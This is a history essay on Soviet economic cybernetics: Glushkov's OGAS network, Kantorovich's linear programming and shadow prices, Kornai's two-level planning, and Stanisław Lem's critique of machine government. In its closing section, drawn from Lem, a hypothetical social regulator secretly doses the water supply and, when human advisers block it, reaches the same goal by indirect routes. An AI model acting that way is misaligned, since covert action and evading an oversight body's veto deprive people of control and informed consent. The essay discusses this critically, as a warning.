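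In the 1970s he developed DISPLAN, a procedure in which planners would revise a plan in a dialogue with the computer. Suppose that, as in the steel order described earlier, planners ask for 5 million more tonnes, and the computer finds that the mills must make 6.25 million because steelmaking itself uses steel. If the mills can make only 5.6 million, the computer shows the gap and the planners look for a way to close it. They might cut somebody's allotment, or pay for a new process that uses a tenth of a tonne of steel per tonne made instead of a fifth. The new process would reduce the requirement to 5/(1 − 0.1), or about 5.56 million tonnes, which the mills could make. The computer works out the consequences of each suggestion, but people have to make the suggestions and decide whether the new process is worth its price.

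This works as a dialogue only if the answers come quickly. In the notation used earlier, *x* = *Mx* + *y* has the solution *x* = (*I* − *M*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the table that leaves any list unchanged. Glushkov and Oleyarsh's *Application of a method of multiplicative representation of the inverse matrix* (1976) deals with writing this inverse as a product of simpler tables for use in a "conversational planning system". With the inverse in this form, when planners change the recipe for one good, only one column of *M* changes, and the computer can correct the old inverse by multiplying in one more factor. With a thousand goods, that takes about a million multiplications, compared with about a billion to compute the inverse from scratch. On a machine that does a million operations a second, the planners would wait about a second instead of a quarter of an hour.

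Glushkov's most radical idea was for the system to handle wages and shop purchases electronically, so that the state could withdraw paper money. He expected this to severely restrict theft, bribery and speculation, since every payment would leave a record. Keldysh approved the rest of the plan but advised him to leave this idea out because it would only stir up controversy. Glushkov sent it separately to the Central Committee, which discussed it several times but never passed a resolution.

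### What the machine would decide

Berg wrote in 1962 that computers would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control", which seems to leave little for planners to do. Glushkov usually claimed less. According to Pikhorovich's admiring *Glushkov and His Ideas* (2022), Glushkov saw the computer as a tool that strengthens the brain as a hammer strengthens the hand or a microscope the eye. On this view, the political leadership would still set the economy's goals, and the computer would collect the figures, check whether a plan balanced and show where it did not.

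The division was less clear in practice, because Glushkov also wanted to reorganise the officials. He thought designers should schedule every office-holder's working day and week, classify duties and documents, and decide who would handle each document and when. The 1964 draft projected that about a million people in accounting, planning and administration would move into production. An official would keep the right to decide, but only on the questions the designers had sent to his desk, at the time they had set. Glushkov saw this as good organisation, but it is close to what Ilyenkov feared, an office built around a description of the clerk.

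### The information barriers

Glushkov justified the scheme with a theory of history, which he explained to the journalist Vitaly Moev in the interview book *The Reins of Power*. In a clan economy, he said, one person could see everything that needed managing. As production grew, people reached a first "information barrier", where a single brain was no longer enough. They got past it by inventing money and trade and by organising managers into a hierarchy. From the 1930s a second barrier approached, he argued, and only computers could take humanity past it. With an automated system, people would again be able to see the whole economy at a glance.

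To measure the second barrier, Glushkov estimated that running the Soviet economy properly took about 10¹⁴ arithmetical operations a year in the 1930s and about 10¹⁶ by the mid-1970s. A person without a machine could do about a million a year, so the country would have needed ten billion planners, more than twice the world's population. A computer doing a million operations a second would need a little over 300 years for the same work, so some 300 such computers could do it in one year.

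By the same estimate, though, the planners of the 1930s needed 100 million people. They managed with far fewer by grouping goods together and leaving much of the detail to managers. Glushkov's count does not measure how much worse the results were, and his computers would have had to make up that loss.

In *Pravda* on 14 October 1962 he had forecast that planning would occupy the entire adult population by 1980 unless the state radically reorganised it. Historians also quote the forecast as a nearly fortyfold growth in planning staff. The two versions are consistent if four to five million people already did such work in 1962, since the Soviet Union had roughly 180 million adults in 1980. The table of inputs grows with the square of the number of goods, so if staff had to grow in proportion to its entries, an economy with a little over six times as many products would need forty times as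 many planners.

However, planners can always work in less detail. By 1980 Soviet adults had not all become planners, even without a national network. Glushkov's supporters could reply that the damage appeared instead in plans that fitted the economy less and less well. That may be true, but it differs from the prediction in *Pravda*.

### What it would cost

Accounts differ on the cost of OGAS, partly because the plan kept growing. The 1964 draft described only the computer network. Glushkov later used the name OGAS for the wider management system that would run on such a network and link the ASUs of enterprises and ministries.

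| Version | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 1964, in Shilov and Kitov | 1 main centre, 50 regional centres, 6,000 local points | About 5 billion rubles, with 300,000 trained staff, by 1975 |
| Glushkov's memoir of 1982, in Malinovsky | 100–200 regional centres, 20,000 local points | About 20 billion rubles over fifteen years |
| Draft of 1975, in Shilov and Kitov | 200 shared centres, 2,500 for groups of enterprises, 22,500 for single enterprises | 40 billion rubles by 1990 |

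In January 1982, when he was dying, Glushkov dictated to his daughter his recollection of what he had told Kosygin about the network programme. He had said that it would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes put together, and that the state would have to organise it in the same way. He had predicted that the first 5 billion rubles would bring in more than 5 billion by the end of the first five-year plan, and that the programme would pay for itself from then on. After three five-year plans, he expected a return of at least 100 billion.

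Some later accounts give the cost as 100 billion rubles with a fivefold return, which would mean savings of 500 billion. The memoir does not support this. The translation in Malinovsky and the separate one in Pikhorovich both give 100 billion as the gain. That is five times 20 billion, so a writer who remembered "fivefold" and "100 billion" could easily have combined them wrongly.

The size of the promise was reasonable. Soviet national income in the mid-1960s was a little under 200 billion rubles a year, so Glushkov was offering an average gain of three or four per cent of national income a year for an outlay of less than one per cent. But his memoir gives no calculation for either number. The nearest thing to a test was the ASU that his institute installed at the Lviv television factory in 1967. Pikhorovich credits it with a 7 per cent rise in output and a 20 per cent fall in stocks. Those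 are good results, but they came from organizing work inside one plant, while the promised 100 billion rubles depended mostly on coordinating thousands of plants.

### The alarm in Washington

American officials were also reading the Soviet enthusiasts. In August 1961 senior research staff at the CIA reported that the Soviets were ready to use cybernetic control for "the shaping of society as a whole" as well as for the economy. The agency set up a special group on Soviet cybernetics under John J. Ford. On 15 October 1962, the day after Glushkov's forecast appeared in *Pravda*, Ford spoke about the threat at the home of the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The attorney general, Robert Kennedy, was among the guests. According to *Baltic Worlds*, the talk was going well until news arrived that the Soviets had missiles in Cuba.

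Ford sent a written summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to President Kennedy. On 20 October, during the missile crisis, Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give Moscow a tremendous advantage. He warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be using feedback to run whole groups of Soviet industries, and that if America kept neglecting cybernetics, "we are finished".

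The president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel of experts, including the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had already given his opinion in a letter of 1 November 1962. Arrow thought that all the Soviet work on mathematical planning amounted to no more than the operations research American corporations did for themselves. The Soviets collected a huge amount of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to make good use of it. He doubted that computers would bring perfect stability to the American economy either, and thought they might serve mainly as "a mystical symbol of accuracy". Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part in the panel's work, remembered the CIA's report as "a fairy story". He joked that the experts could have secured years of funding for American research in his field by finding a real danger.

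The CIA nevertheless continued to issue warnings. In February 1964 it sent about a hundred officials a secret report that mentioned Soviet plans for a "Unified Information Net" and said that architects were designing its Moscow centre for a site already chosen. At the time, the institute that was to develop the system still had no building.

Ford and Schlesinger were partly right. Kosygin commissioned a national system from Glushkov within weeks of Schlesinger's memo, and the project was supposed to be secret. But Arrow's doubts were better founded than their fears, because he asked what anyone had managed to do with the data. After leaving his post, Wiesner went to the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

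## Kantorovich and the case for planning by calculated prices

Leonid Kantorovich (1912–1986), a mathematician in Leningrad, found a use for Soviet economic data long before Arrow doubted that the Soviets could use it. In 1939 he worked out how to divide limited machines and materials among competing uses to get the most from them, and the same calculation put a price on each machine-hour and each tonne of material. He spent much of his later life trying to persuade Soviet officials to plan the economy with these prices.

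### The plywood problem

Kantorovich started from a question from engineers at the Plywood Trust, a state concern. Their veneer-cutting machines ran at different speeds, and they wanted to know which of several materials each machine should cut. Boldyrev and Düppe (2020), in *Programming the USSR*, date the request to 1938. Gardner (1990) dates it to 1937 and gives a different question, how to cut plywood sheets with the least waste. Kantorovich's 1939 booklet treats the Trust's problem as one of dividing work among machines, so Boldyrev and Düppe are probably right about the question.

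*Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), the English version of that booklet, explains the method using the example of a workshop that makes an item out of two parts. In a day a milling machine can make 10 of the first part or 20 of the second, a turret lathe 20 or 30, and an automatic lathe 30 or 80. The shop has three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe. If each machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the shop finishes 77 items a day. If the turret lathes make only the first part, the automatic lathe makes only the second, and the milling machines make up the difference, it finishes 86, which is 11 per cent more.

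An engineer can find this answer by common sense, but not when there are dozens of machines and parts. Kantorovich's method gives each part a number, which he called a resolving multiplier. A machine's score on a part is its daily output times that number, and each machine makes the part on which it scores highest. Suppose the multiplier is 2 for the first part and 1 for the second. A turret lathe then scores 40 on the first part and 30 on the second, while the automatic lathe scores 60 and 80. A milling machine scores 20 on either, so its time can be divided between them to make the totals of the two parts equal. With many machines, the calculation starts from guessed multipliers and corrects them step by step.

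This began linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and the limits on resources can be written as linear formulas. Kantorovich showed that the same mathematics applied to cutting timber, burning fuel, routing freight and sowing land. He recalled a delegate to the 1939 party congress from a province where barley grew better in the north and wheat in the south, but planners had divided the acreage of every crop equally among the districts.

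Kantorovich thought such problems arose mostly in the Soviet economy. A capitalist, he wrote, makes whatever sells at the highest price, but a Soviet factory had to deliver every item in the plan in the right proportions. He also thought the method was strategically valuable, so when he published a purely mathematical version in 1940, he left out any reference to the booklet to keep foreigners from finding the practical applications. American mathematicians and economists developed the same theory independently during the 1940s.

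### A small plan in full

An invented factory shows where the prices come from. A batch of product A takes 6 machine-hours and 1 tonne of steel, and a batch of product B takes 4 machine-hours and 2 tonnes. The factory has 24 machine-hours and 6 tonnes of steel. The planners value a batch of A at 5 and a batch of B at 4, so they want to maximise

5A + 4B, subject to 6A + 4B ≤ 24 and A + 2B ≤ 6,

with neither A nor B below zero.

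On a graph, each limit is a straight line, and the possible plans fill the four-sided area under both lines. Value changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so no plan can beat the best corner. Making nothing is worth 0, four batches of A alone are worth 20, and three batches of B alone are worth 12. The best plan is where the lines cross, at A = 3 and B = 1.5, which is worth 15 + 6 = 21.

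If the factory gets one more machine-hour, the lines cross at A = 3.25 and B = 1.375 and the value rises to 21.75, so the extra hour is worth 0.75. If it gets one more tonne of steel instead, the lines cross at A = 2.5 and B = 2.25 and the value rises to 21.5, so the tonne is worth 0.5. These are shadow prices, the amounts by which the goal would improve with one more unit of each scarce resource. The planners can also find both at once by requiring that the resources in a batch be worth as much as the batch. If *h* is the price of an hour and *s* the price of a tonne, then 6*h* + *s* = 5 and 4*h* + 2*s* = 4, which gives 0.75 and 0.5 again. At these prices the 24 hours and 6 tonnes are worth 18 + 3 = 21, the same as the plan.

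Someone who has never seen the plan can use the prices to judge a proposal. Suppose an engineer suggests a product C that takes 5 hours and 2 tonnes and is worth 4.5. The resources cost 3.75 + 1 = 4.75, so the factory should not make it.

The prices hold only within limits, since beyond 36 machine-hours, for example, the factory would have no steel left to use an extra hour on. They also depend on the values that the planners chose at the start:

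| Value of a batch of B | Best plan | Value of the plan | Price of a machine-hour | Price of a tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 A and 1.5 B | 21 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3 A and 1.5 B | 27 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 3 B | 36 | 0 | 6 |

When the planners revalue B at 8, the factory makes the same goods, but the price of steel rises to seven times its earlier level because B uses so much of it. When they revalue B at 12, the factory makes only B, and half the machine-hours go unused and have a price of zero. The plan stays the same for any value of B between 3⅓ and 10, so planners with only a rough idea of their goal may still order the right quantities. They cannot rely on the prices in the same way, because the prices change whenever the goal does.

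### Prices that did not come from labour

Soviet economics rested on the labour theory of value. In Marx's version, the value of a good is the labour time society needs to make it under normal conditions, and machines and materials only pass on the labour that went into them. In the example above, scarcity and the planners' wishes alone raise the price of steel sevenfold, although every worker who makes or uses it does the same work as before.

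In 1942 Kantorovich wrote a book-length account of planning for the whole economy, and his friend Sobolev, who later signed the article defending cybernetics, sent it to Gosplan. As Kantorovich remembered the meeting at Gosplan, the statistician Boris Yastremskii told him that the person who talked about an optimum was "the fascist Pareto", meaning the Italian economist. In 1944 the head of Gosplan's statistical agency, Vladimir Starovsky, wrote that Gosplan could make no practical use of Kantorovich's suggestions. Kantorovich thought it was dangerous to continue and put the subject aside. After the war he did calculations for the atomic bomb.

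A colleague reopened the question in July 1954 by writing to the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, promising that optimisation would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 per cent. Nobody had tried optimisation on a scale that could support such a figure. Starovsky and the Gosplan economist Gennady Sorokin replied that Kantorovich's prices contradicted the labour theory of value, that his measure of the return on investment resembled the capitalist rate of profit, and that a national calculation would need too much information. But they accepted his method for cutting materials and planning transport at the local level.

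Kantorovich then renamed the resolving multipliers "most expedient valuations" and later "objectively determined valuations", which allowed him to avoid the word "price". He also argued from Marx, who counted only socially necessary labour. Kantorovich took this to refer to a norm and reasoned that an hour lost through a bad plan is not necessary, so only the best plan can show how much labour society needs, and only a socialist state can draw up such a plan for a whole country. The economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, who worked in the same movement, could not tell when Kantorovich said such things out of conviction and when for tactical reasons.

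The orthodox economists were right that the two theories conflict. Two of them, Kronrod and Boyarsky, wrote to the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1964 that treating land or equipment as a source of value alongside labour produced a theory "in glaring contradiction with economic reality". The American economist Robert Campbell had welcomed the same conflict in 1961, arguing that Kantorovich's ideas would force Soviet economists to free themselves from Marxist limits. Kolmogorov had given the best answer at the mathematical economists' conference of April 1960, when he said that any resemblance to Western theories of marginal utility came from the mathematics common to all maximisation problems. If so, people who disagree about who creates a society's wealth can still agree on how to divide veneer cutting among machines.

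After several failed nominations, Kantorovich received the Lenin Prize in 1965 with the economists Viktor Novozhilov and Vasily Nemchinov. In 1975 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with the American Tjalling Koopmans. The quarrel had obscured the fact that both camps believed experts could work out correct prices objectively. Orekhovsky (2021) suggests that this confidence, more than dogmatism, explains why the Soviet state kept control of prices until 1991.

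### Letting firms decide

Kantorovich thought that socialism needed mathematics more than capitalism did. *Soviet Mathematics and Economic Theory in the Past Century* (Boldyrev, 2024) quotes a 1960 talk that compares a hanging chain with a slide. The chain falls into its curve whether or not the person holding it knows any mathematics, but the slide gives the fastest descent only if its designer can calculate the shape. On this view, planners are in the designer's position. Koopmans concluded more generally from the same theory that the methods for managing scarcity apply to every economic system.

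If the centre could calculate the right prices, it could give fewer orders. It would announce the prices, and each enterprise would use knowledge the centre lacked to choose its own products and methods. Novozhilov called this indirect centralisation. Nemchinov proposed that enterprises bid for state orders, make contracts with their suppliers and sell anything above the plan at negotiated prices.

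Kosygin, by then prime minister, began a reform in 1965 that adopted part of this. It reduced the number of targets and rewarded factories for sales and profit. Nikolai Fedorenko directed the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute (CEMI), which had opened in Moscow in 1963. His *Problems of Raising Efficiency* (1967) examined how the first factories had fared. The reform let a factory keep part of its profit for new equipment, but tied the amount to the value of the machinery it already owned. A factory that sold idle machines could therefore lose money for new ones, and 43 enterprises had sold surplus equipment worth only 0.1 per cent of their fixed capital. The rule rewarded managers for keeping machines that did the country no good. Fedorenko called the measure by which a firm judges itself its local criterion, and he thought the main problem of the reform was to make this criterion agree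 with the goal for the whole economy.

Prices were supposed to bring this about, but the State Committee on Prices still fixed them for hundreds of thousands of products and left them unchanged for years. Fedorenko found it odd that officials admitted they could not plan every pin from Moscow, yet thought they could fix its price. In the invented factory, suppose the planners now value B at 8, but a machine-hour still costs 0.75 and a tonne of steel 0.5. A batch of A brings no profit, while a batch of B costs 4 and brings in 8. A manager working for profit would put all 24 machine-hours into B, make 6 batches, and order 12 tonnes of steel when there are only 6. Fedorenko wanted the state to revise prices whenever it substantially revised the plan, to fix only the most important ones centrally, and to leave many others to ministries and contracts between firms.

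CEMI developed these ideas into the System of Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE). Its economists wanted a single system in which computers would help draw up the best plan at every level, from the enterprise to Gosplan, and prices, credit and contracts would lead enterprises to carry it out. Ericson (2018), in *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE*, reports that Gosplan's planners used the results of optimisation only in preliminary discussions. When the state tried some of the recommendations in a few places, they worked as expected under sheltered conditions but disrupted the surrounding economy, and officials shut the experiments down. The disruption may have arisen partly because a factory that pursues profit can do damage if its suppliers still follow planners' orders.

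Even perfect prices would only rule out wasteful products and methods, and somebody would still have to set the quantities. At 0.75 an hour and 0.5 a tonne, a batch of A costs 5 to make and a batch of B costs 4, so the original factory breaks even on both. Its manager therefore has no reason to choose 3 batches of A and 1.5 of B over some other mix.

### Quotas down, prices up

In Budapest, the economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták reversed the direction of the messages, so that the centre sends quantities to the branches of industry and the branches send back shadow prices. The exchange gives the centre information about each industry's technology, which it cannot know directly, and gives each industry information about what the others need. Kornai and Lipták (1965) proved in *Two-Level Planning* that under certain conditions this exchange leads to the same result as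 a single calculation using all the data.

Kornai's *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions* (1975) sets out a model in which the centre tells each sector how much of its product to supply at home and how much labour and material it may use. Each sector calculates how much foreign currency it could earn within those limits and how much more it would earn with one more unit of each resource. The centre then gradually moves resources to wherever they would earn most. In round *N*, it gives the new allocation a weight of 1/*N* and the previous plan the rest, and it averages the reported prices in the same way.

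In an example with invented numbers, an economy has two sectors and 100,000 workers. The chemical sector earns 4,000 dollars for each of its first 40,000 workers, who fill its good plants, and 1,000 dollars for each additional worker. The textile sector earns 2,000 dollars per worker. The central planners don't know these figures and start by assigning half the workers to each sector.

| Round | Workers in chemicals and textiles | Reported worth of one more worker, in dollars | Total earnings, in millions | Highest possible earnings, as estimated so far |
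|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 and 50,000 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 270 | 320 |
| 2 | 25,000 and 75,000 | 4,000 and 2,000 | 250 | 310 |
| 3 | 50,000 and 50,000 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 270 | 280 |
| 4 | 37,500 and 62,500 | 4,000 and 2,000 | 275 | 280 |

After round 1 textiles report the higher price, so the centre provisionally gives them all the workers. Averaging this allocation with the equal split leaves 25,000 workers in chemicals, which is too few, and earnings fall. After round 2 the average reported price is 2,500 for chemicals and 2,000 for textiles, so the centre provisionally gives all the workers to chemicals. The average of the three allocations is again an equal split. Both average reported prices are then 2,000, so the centre may favour either sector, and in the table it chooses textiles.

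The centre uses the estimate in the last column to decide when to stop. After round 3, it values the 100,000 workers at 2,000 each, or 200 million in total. It then adds the value the chemical sector reports for places at its good plants. Room for one more worker there would have been worth 3,000 in rounds 1 and 3 and nothing in round 2. The average is 2,000, so the 40,000 places are worth 80 million. Total earnings cannot exceed the sum of these two values, 280 million. If the centre will accept a plan within 5 million of the best, it can stop after round 4. The best plan puts 40,000 workers in chemicals and earns the full 280 million.

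Kornai described the rounds as a game. The centre moves by allocating resources and the sectors move by pricing them, all on paper, until neither side has much left to gain. He pointed out that the procedure resembled the ordinary bargaining between planners and ministries, except that calculated prices replaced pleading. It still depended on truthful reports, and Kornai imagined charging sectors for resources at the prices they reported, so that a sector that exaggerated would run at a loss.

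The swings in the table occur because each shadow price holds only within a limited range. The chemical sector's reported price of 4,000 applies to the next 15,000 workers at most, but the centre reacts as though it applied to all 100,000. Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, identified this as the main difficulty with the method and proposed two procedures that use each price only within the range where it holds.

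### What the economy is for

Kornai could use foreign currency as the goal because the existing state plan had already fixed what households and public services would consume. CEMI's economists wanted a single measure for a national plan to maximise across the whole economy, which they called the optimality criterion. They argued over it for years, and the main proposals differed on who should have the final say.

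Novozhilov started from a list of final goods that someone had already chosen and looked for the plan that made them with the least labour. His prices were in hours of work, which suited Marxists. But before planners can add an engineer's hours to a porter's, they must decide how many of one equal one of the other. Katsenelinboigen (1986), in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*, objected that the model could not do this properly because Marxist theory neglected the price of labour. He also objected that the model could not be used to decide what to produce, because the list of goods was fixed in advance.

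Kantorovich left the political leadership to set the proportions of the final goods. The mathematicians would then find the plan that produced the most in those proportions, as the workshop of 1939 produced the most complete items. This division of work kept the scientists out of politics, and any government could have used it. But if the leaders chose the wrong proportions, even an efficient plan would produce the wrong goods. Output of any good beyond its share is also assigned no value under strict proportions.

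Nemchinov wanted scientists to set the goal by working out rational norms of consumption. Specialists can estimate how much food or floor space a person needs. But if the country cannot meet all the norms, somebody has to decide whether a family should get better meals before another room, and measurements of the human body cannot settle that choice.

The mathematician Viktor Volkonskii proposed a criterion based on consumer demand. This came closest to giving people what they wanted, but shop demand gives more weight to people with higher incomes, and Soviet incomes depended largely on state wage scales. Demand also gives no guidance on defence or on investment for future generations. Others, including Katsenelinboigen, spoke more broadly of maximising people's satisfaction, which could in principle cover such things. That approach required a common scale of usefulness for all goods, and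 it looked to the orthodox like the bourgeois theory of utility.

Gosplan did not want any of these criteria to direct the economy. According to Ericson, it dismissed CEMI's optimal plans as forecasts, which lacked the force of an order. Gosplan was partly defending its own position, but it also objected on principle, because setting the country's goals was the party's job and a scientist who offered a formula for the goal was offering to take over that job. A published formula would also have let anyone check whether the leaders' decisions agreed with it.

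Planners using DISPLAN, Glushkov's planning dialogue, stopped when they liked the result, so nobody had to write the goal down. Linear programming finds the best plan by itself, but only after somebody has defined exactly what "best" means. Glushkov also wanted officials to manage the economy directly from one data bank, while Kantorovich's followers wanted to send firms prices and leave the details to them. The difference was smaller in practice. To calculate the prices in one go, the centre needs the same table of inputs that Glushkov needed, and Ericson describes SOFE as the software for a computer network like the planned OGAS.

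Liberal Soviet critics rejected both kinds of scheme, arguing in the 1960s that only a market, with wider ownership and the party out of the economy, could fix the economy's problems. Katsenelinboigen reports that they saw the hopes for mathematics and computers as an attempt to build "a golden cage". He granted that political leaders had liked the new methods because they seemed to promise a better economy without loss of power. But he thought the critics confused a modern market with an oriental bazaar, and that a market economy would need people trained in the same mathematics. In 1983 Konstantin Chernenko, who became party leader the following year, attacked CEMI in a speech on ideology.

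## Lem's essays on machines that regulate society

The liberal critics who saw optimal planning as a golden cage wanted a market instead. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) shared more of the planners' outlook. He thought of society as a system of signals and corrections, and he used that idea in *Dialogues* (1957) to explain why central planning goes wrong and in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) to argue against electrocracy, his word for government by machines.

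Lem, who had trained in medicine, learned English to read books such as Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which he worked through slowly with a dictionary. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski, 2018) recounts that he hid the subject in an early novel under the invented name "mechaneuristics", but the people deciding whether to publish the book still accused him of smuggling it in. As late as 1955, a Polish dictionary of philosophy called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". *What Did Lem Think Over?* (Dzida, Jędrejek and Łukasik, 2022) quotes a 1964 remark in which Lem said he had looked for philosophy less among philosophers than among cyberneticians, physicists and biologists.

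### Delay, overload and force

*Dialogues* consists of eight conversations between Hylas, an enthusiast, and Philonous, who corrects him. Lem borrowed both names from the philosopher George Berkeley. The first six deal mainly with consciousness and whether a machine could have it, and the seventh, which is the longest, deals with society.

Philonous begins with delay, which can make a society oscillate just as it does a heating system. Under capitalism, he says, the most important delay is between a change in demand and the resulting change in supply. Hylas asks whether crises are then "the epilepsy of capitalism", and Philonous agrees, with reservations. Under socialism the main delay comes from distance, because news of a shortage has to travel from the edge of the system to the centre, and the order has to travel back.

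An invented example shows why the length of the path matters. A country needs 100 million pairs of shoes a year and has been making 80 million. Each year the planners change the order by the whole shortage or surplus in the latest report, and the factories fill it exactly.

| Age of the report | Output in the following years, in millions of pairs |
|---|---|
| Covers the year just ended | 100, 100, 100, and so on |
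| One year older | 100, 120, 120, 100, 80, 80, then the same again |
| Two years older | 100, 120, 140, 140, 120, 80, 40, 20 |

The planners follow the same sensible rule in every row. They succeed at once with fresh reports, never settle with reports one year older, and swing more and more widely with reports two years older.

Philonous thinks centralisation makes such delays worse. As the people in power regulate more of production themselves, the work exceeds what they can handle, so they enlarge the central apparatus, and signals then pass through more layers of offices. He compares the result to an animal without automatic reactions, which would have to control its heartbeat, breathing and digestion deliberately and would have no attention left for anything else. Decisions also "flee up" because subordinates pass them to their superiors.

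Centralisation slows signals down and also blocks some of them. In the shoe example, if factories make 80 million pairs but report 95 million, the planners will order only 5 million more, even if the report is up to date.

Philonous argues that a badly regulated society can last a long time because rulers can hold it steady by force, whereas an animal population survives unchanged only if it is stable in itself. Repression makes people easier to predict by limiting what they can do. But it doesn't remove the causes of society's swings, and he thinks these swings have generally grown until a revolution destroyed the system.

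Lem supported none of this with names, dates or figures. Majewski attributes the omission partly to censorship and partly to the difficulty of turning such abstract statements into particulars. Lem's account is therefore an argument from analogy, and its vocabulary could be abused. In 1974 another Polish author, Józef Kossecki, connected the eighteenth-century partitions of Poland with the lack of a class strong enough to serve as the nation's "homeostat", which merely gives a weak state a technical name. Lem's account of delay is better because it describes a mechanism and implies that longer paths produce wider swings, which an economist could check.

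In 1957 Lem still expected science to cure these faults. Philonous sketches a society without harmful delays and describes politicians as untrained healers of social ailments. He admits that a real cybernetic sociology does not exist yet, but in his last speech he declares that people will build a better world.

### Lost illusions

For the second edition, in 1972, Lem left the text unchanged and added four essays. In his preface of August 1971, which the Slovak edition *Dialógy* (Lem, 2019) includes, he called the book a testimony to an almost boundless optimism that he had shared with other enthusiasts of the 1950s. He thought every scientific revolution had this effect, leading people to expect knowledge to grow in a straight line from then on, without the detours that had led to the discovery. Cybernetics had not ended specialisation in science, and computers had not become people's equal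 partners, but they had become indispensable in running the world economy. Information theory had also unexpectedly proved useful in theoretical physics.

Lem thought the part of the book about government had aged less than the rest, and one of the new essays extends it to the everyday running of a planned economy. Suppose a ministry orders ten bridges but allots steel for only seven. The ten managers are officially colleagues, but each can finish only with steel meant for somebody else. They therefore compete as firms do in a market, although the plan doesn't provide for competition and the law forbids it. Managers with friends at the steel depot get the steel they need and finish their bridges.

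Some people defended such informal networks by arguing that chance would otherwise decide which part of an impossible plan was fulfilled. Lem replied that chance never decides, because the people who carry out a plan are not programmed automata. Each starts by following the rules, meets obstacles and turns to personal connections. These networks then disturb other parts of the economy, and the central authority loses sight of what is happening.

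This is a more serious fault than delay. Faster computers could shorten the path of a signal, but the steel that changes hands between friends never appears in a report. Lem later said he was astonished by how far events had confirmed the diagnosis. Majewski also thinks it accurate, but he points out that it had no practical effect, and the press ignored the new edition.

### Why nobody would understand the regulator

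In the fourth chapter of *Summa Technologiae*, Lem considered what would happen if people handed the regulation of a society to a machine. He began by observing that people once knew how their own hammers and bows worked. No one person understands every device now in use, but the members of a society together understand them all. He thought cybernetics might produce devices that nobody understood.

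Lem arrived at this idea by asking how anyone could build a machine cleverer than its designer. An algorithm sets out every step in advance, so a designer who writes the whole algorithm limits how clever the machine can be. Lem's answer was that people often get results without knowing the steps. Someone who jumps over a ditch solves a hard problem in mechanics without being able to write down a single equation. Experimenters had fed powdered iron to ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, and then influenced their movements with a magnet, making a controllable system out of parts they hardly understood. Lem conceded that such trials had not yet led to a breakthrough.

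Lem argued that a society has no algorithm because it can respond differently when the same situation recurs. Only a very complex regulator could cope with so complex a system. He concluded that such a regulator would be a black box even to its makers and would have to learn from its mistakes.

### A steel mill that works too well

Lem first tested the idea on a single firm. The British management theorist Stafford Beer, whom Lem took for an American, had proposed a steel mill with a "brain" modelled on a living organism. The brain would respond to every disturbance in supplies, labour or demand by reorganising the mill until it was stable again. Lem asked what such a mill was entitled to do, since an organism will do anything to survive, including harming other organisms. He asked whether the mill would ruin its competitors, and whether it would turn itself into a plastics factory if the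 world stopped needing steel.

Beer had put a board of owners above the machine to settle general questions. Lem thought this only appeared to take moral decisions away from the machine, because a machine told to run the mill in the best way will cut pay or dismiss workers whenever its calculations require it. If it has to consult a manager about each such step, it no longer regulates the mill, but if it acts alone, it could run the mill so well that it bankrupts every rival and damages the whole country's economy.

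The designers might write labour law into the steel mill's program. Lem expected this to protect the workers but perhaps shift the harm to competitors or foreign steelmakers. A mill programmed to account for those producers' interests too would be a different and less efficient machine. The original machine could not warn anyone about such side effects because it has no way to recognise them as harm.

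### Tooth decay and the birth rate

Designers might then set one large regulator over all the small ones to enforce labour law, fair competition and full employment. Lem expected it to learn by trial and error, perhaps leading the country through a series of terrible crises first. Its instructions might also conflict, for instance by requiring both rapid automation and less unemployment.

Lem then supposed that the regulator had learned and that the economy was finally steady. It forecasts that the population will soon outgrow what the economy can provide. It also has data on a harmless chemical that reduces the number of days a year on which women can conceive from more than a hundred to several. The regulator decides to add the chemical to the water supply secretly, because people who knew would drink from wells and rivers. Lem called such government by secrecy "cryptocracy".

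The designers can guard against this case by requiring the machine to publish every change it intends and giving a human advisory body the power to block changes. The advisers then stop the plan for the water supply. But the machine still has its task, and if the advisers block it several times, it will reach the same result less directly, perhaps by favouring late marriages or making small families more profitable.

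In Lem's main example, two medicines together cause a harm that nobody foresees. One prevents tooth decay but also causes a mutation that has no effect on fertility by itself. The other, long used against baldness in men, has caused a different mutation. A person who inherits both mutations is less fertile. The regulator detects that population growth falls where people take the tooth medicine and reports this to the advisers, as the rules require. The advisers test the medicine on animals, which lack the mutation caused by the baldness medicine, and find nothing wrong. The regulator promotes the tooth medicine, and the birth rate falls over the generations.

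The machine has no information about genes and keeps using a correlation that works, though nobody has lied or broken a rule. Lem insisted that it was only a device searching millions of social facts for connections, not an "electronic Satan". He suggested that after a century the machine might have brought prosperity but also caused every sixth child to grow a short tail, or lowered average intelligence because clever people are harder to regulate. No designer could forbid all such results in advance, since nobody would think of them.

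### The argument in steps

Lem's case against electrocracy has five premises:

1. Only a very complex regulator can keep a society within chosen limits.
2. Nobody can write out the rules of so complex a regulator, so its makers must let it learn, and they will know it only by its inputs and outputs.
3. Such a regulator acts on correlations and has no account of their causes.
4. Some measures that keep the chosen quantities steady will injure people in ways that nobody thought to forbid.
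5. The people supervising it will usually fail to connect the injury with the measure in time.

Therefore a society that gives such a machine power will suffer harms that nobody chose, and it should not do so.

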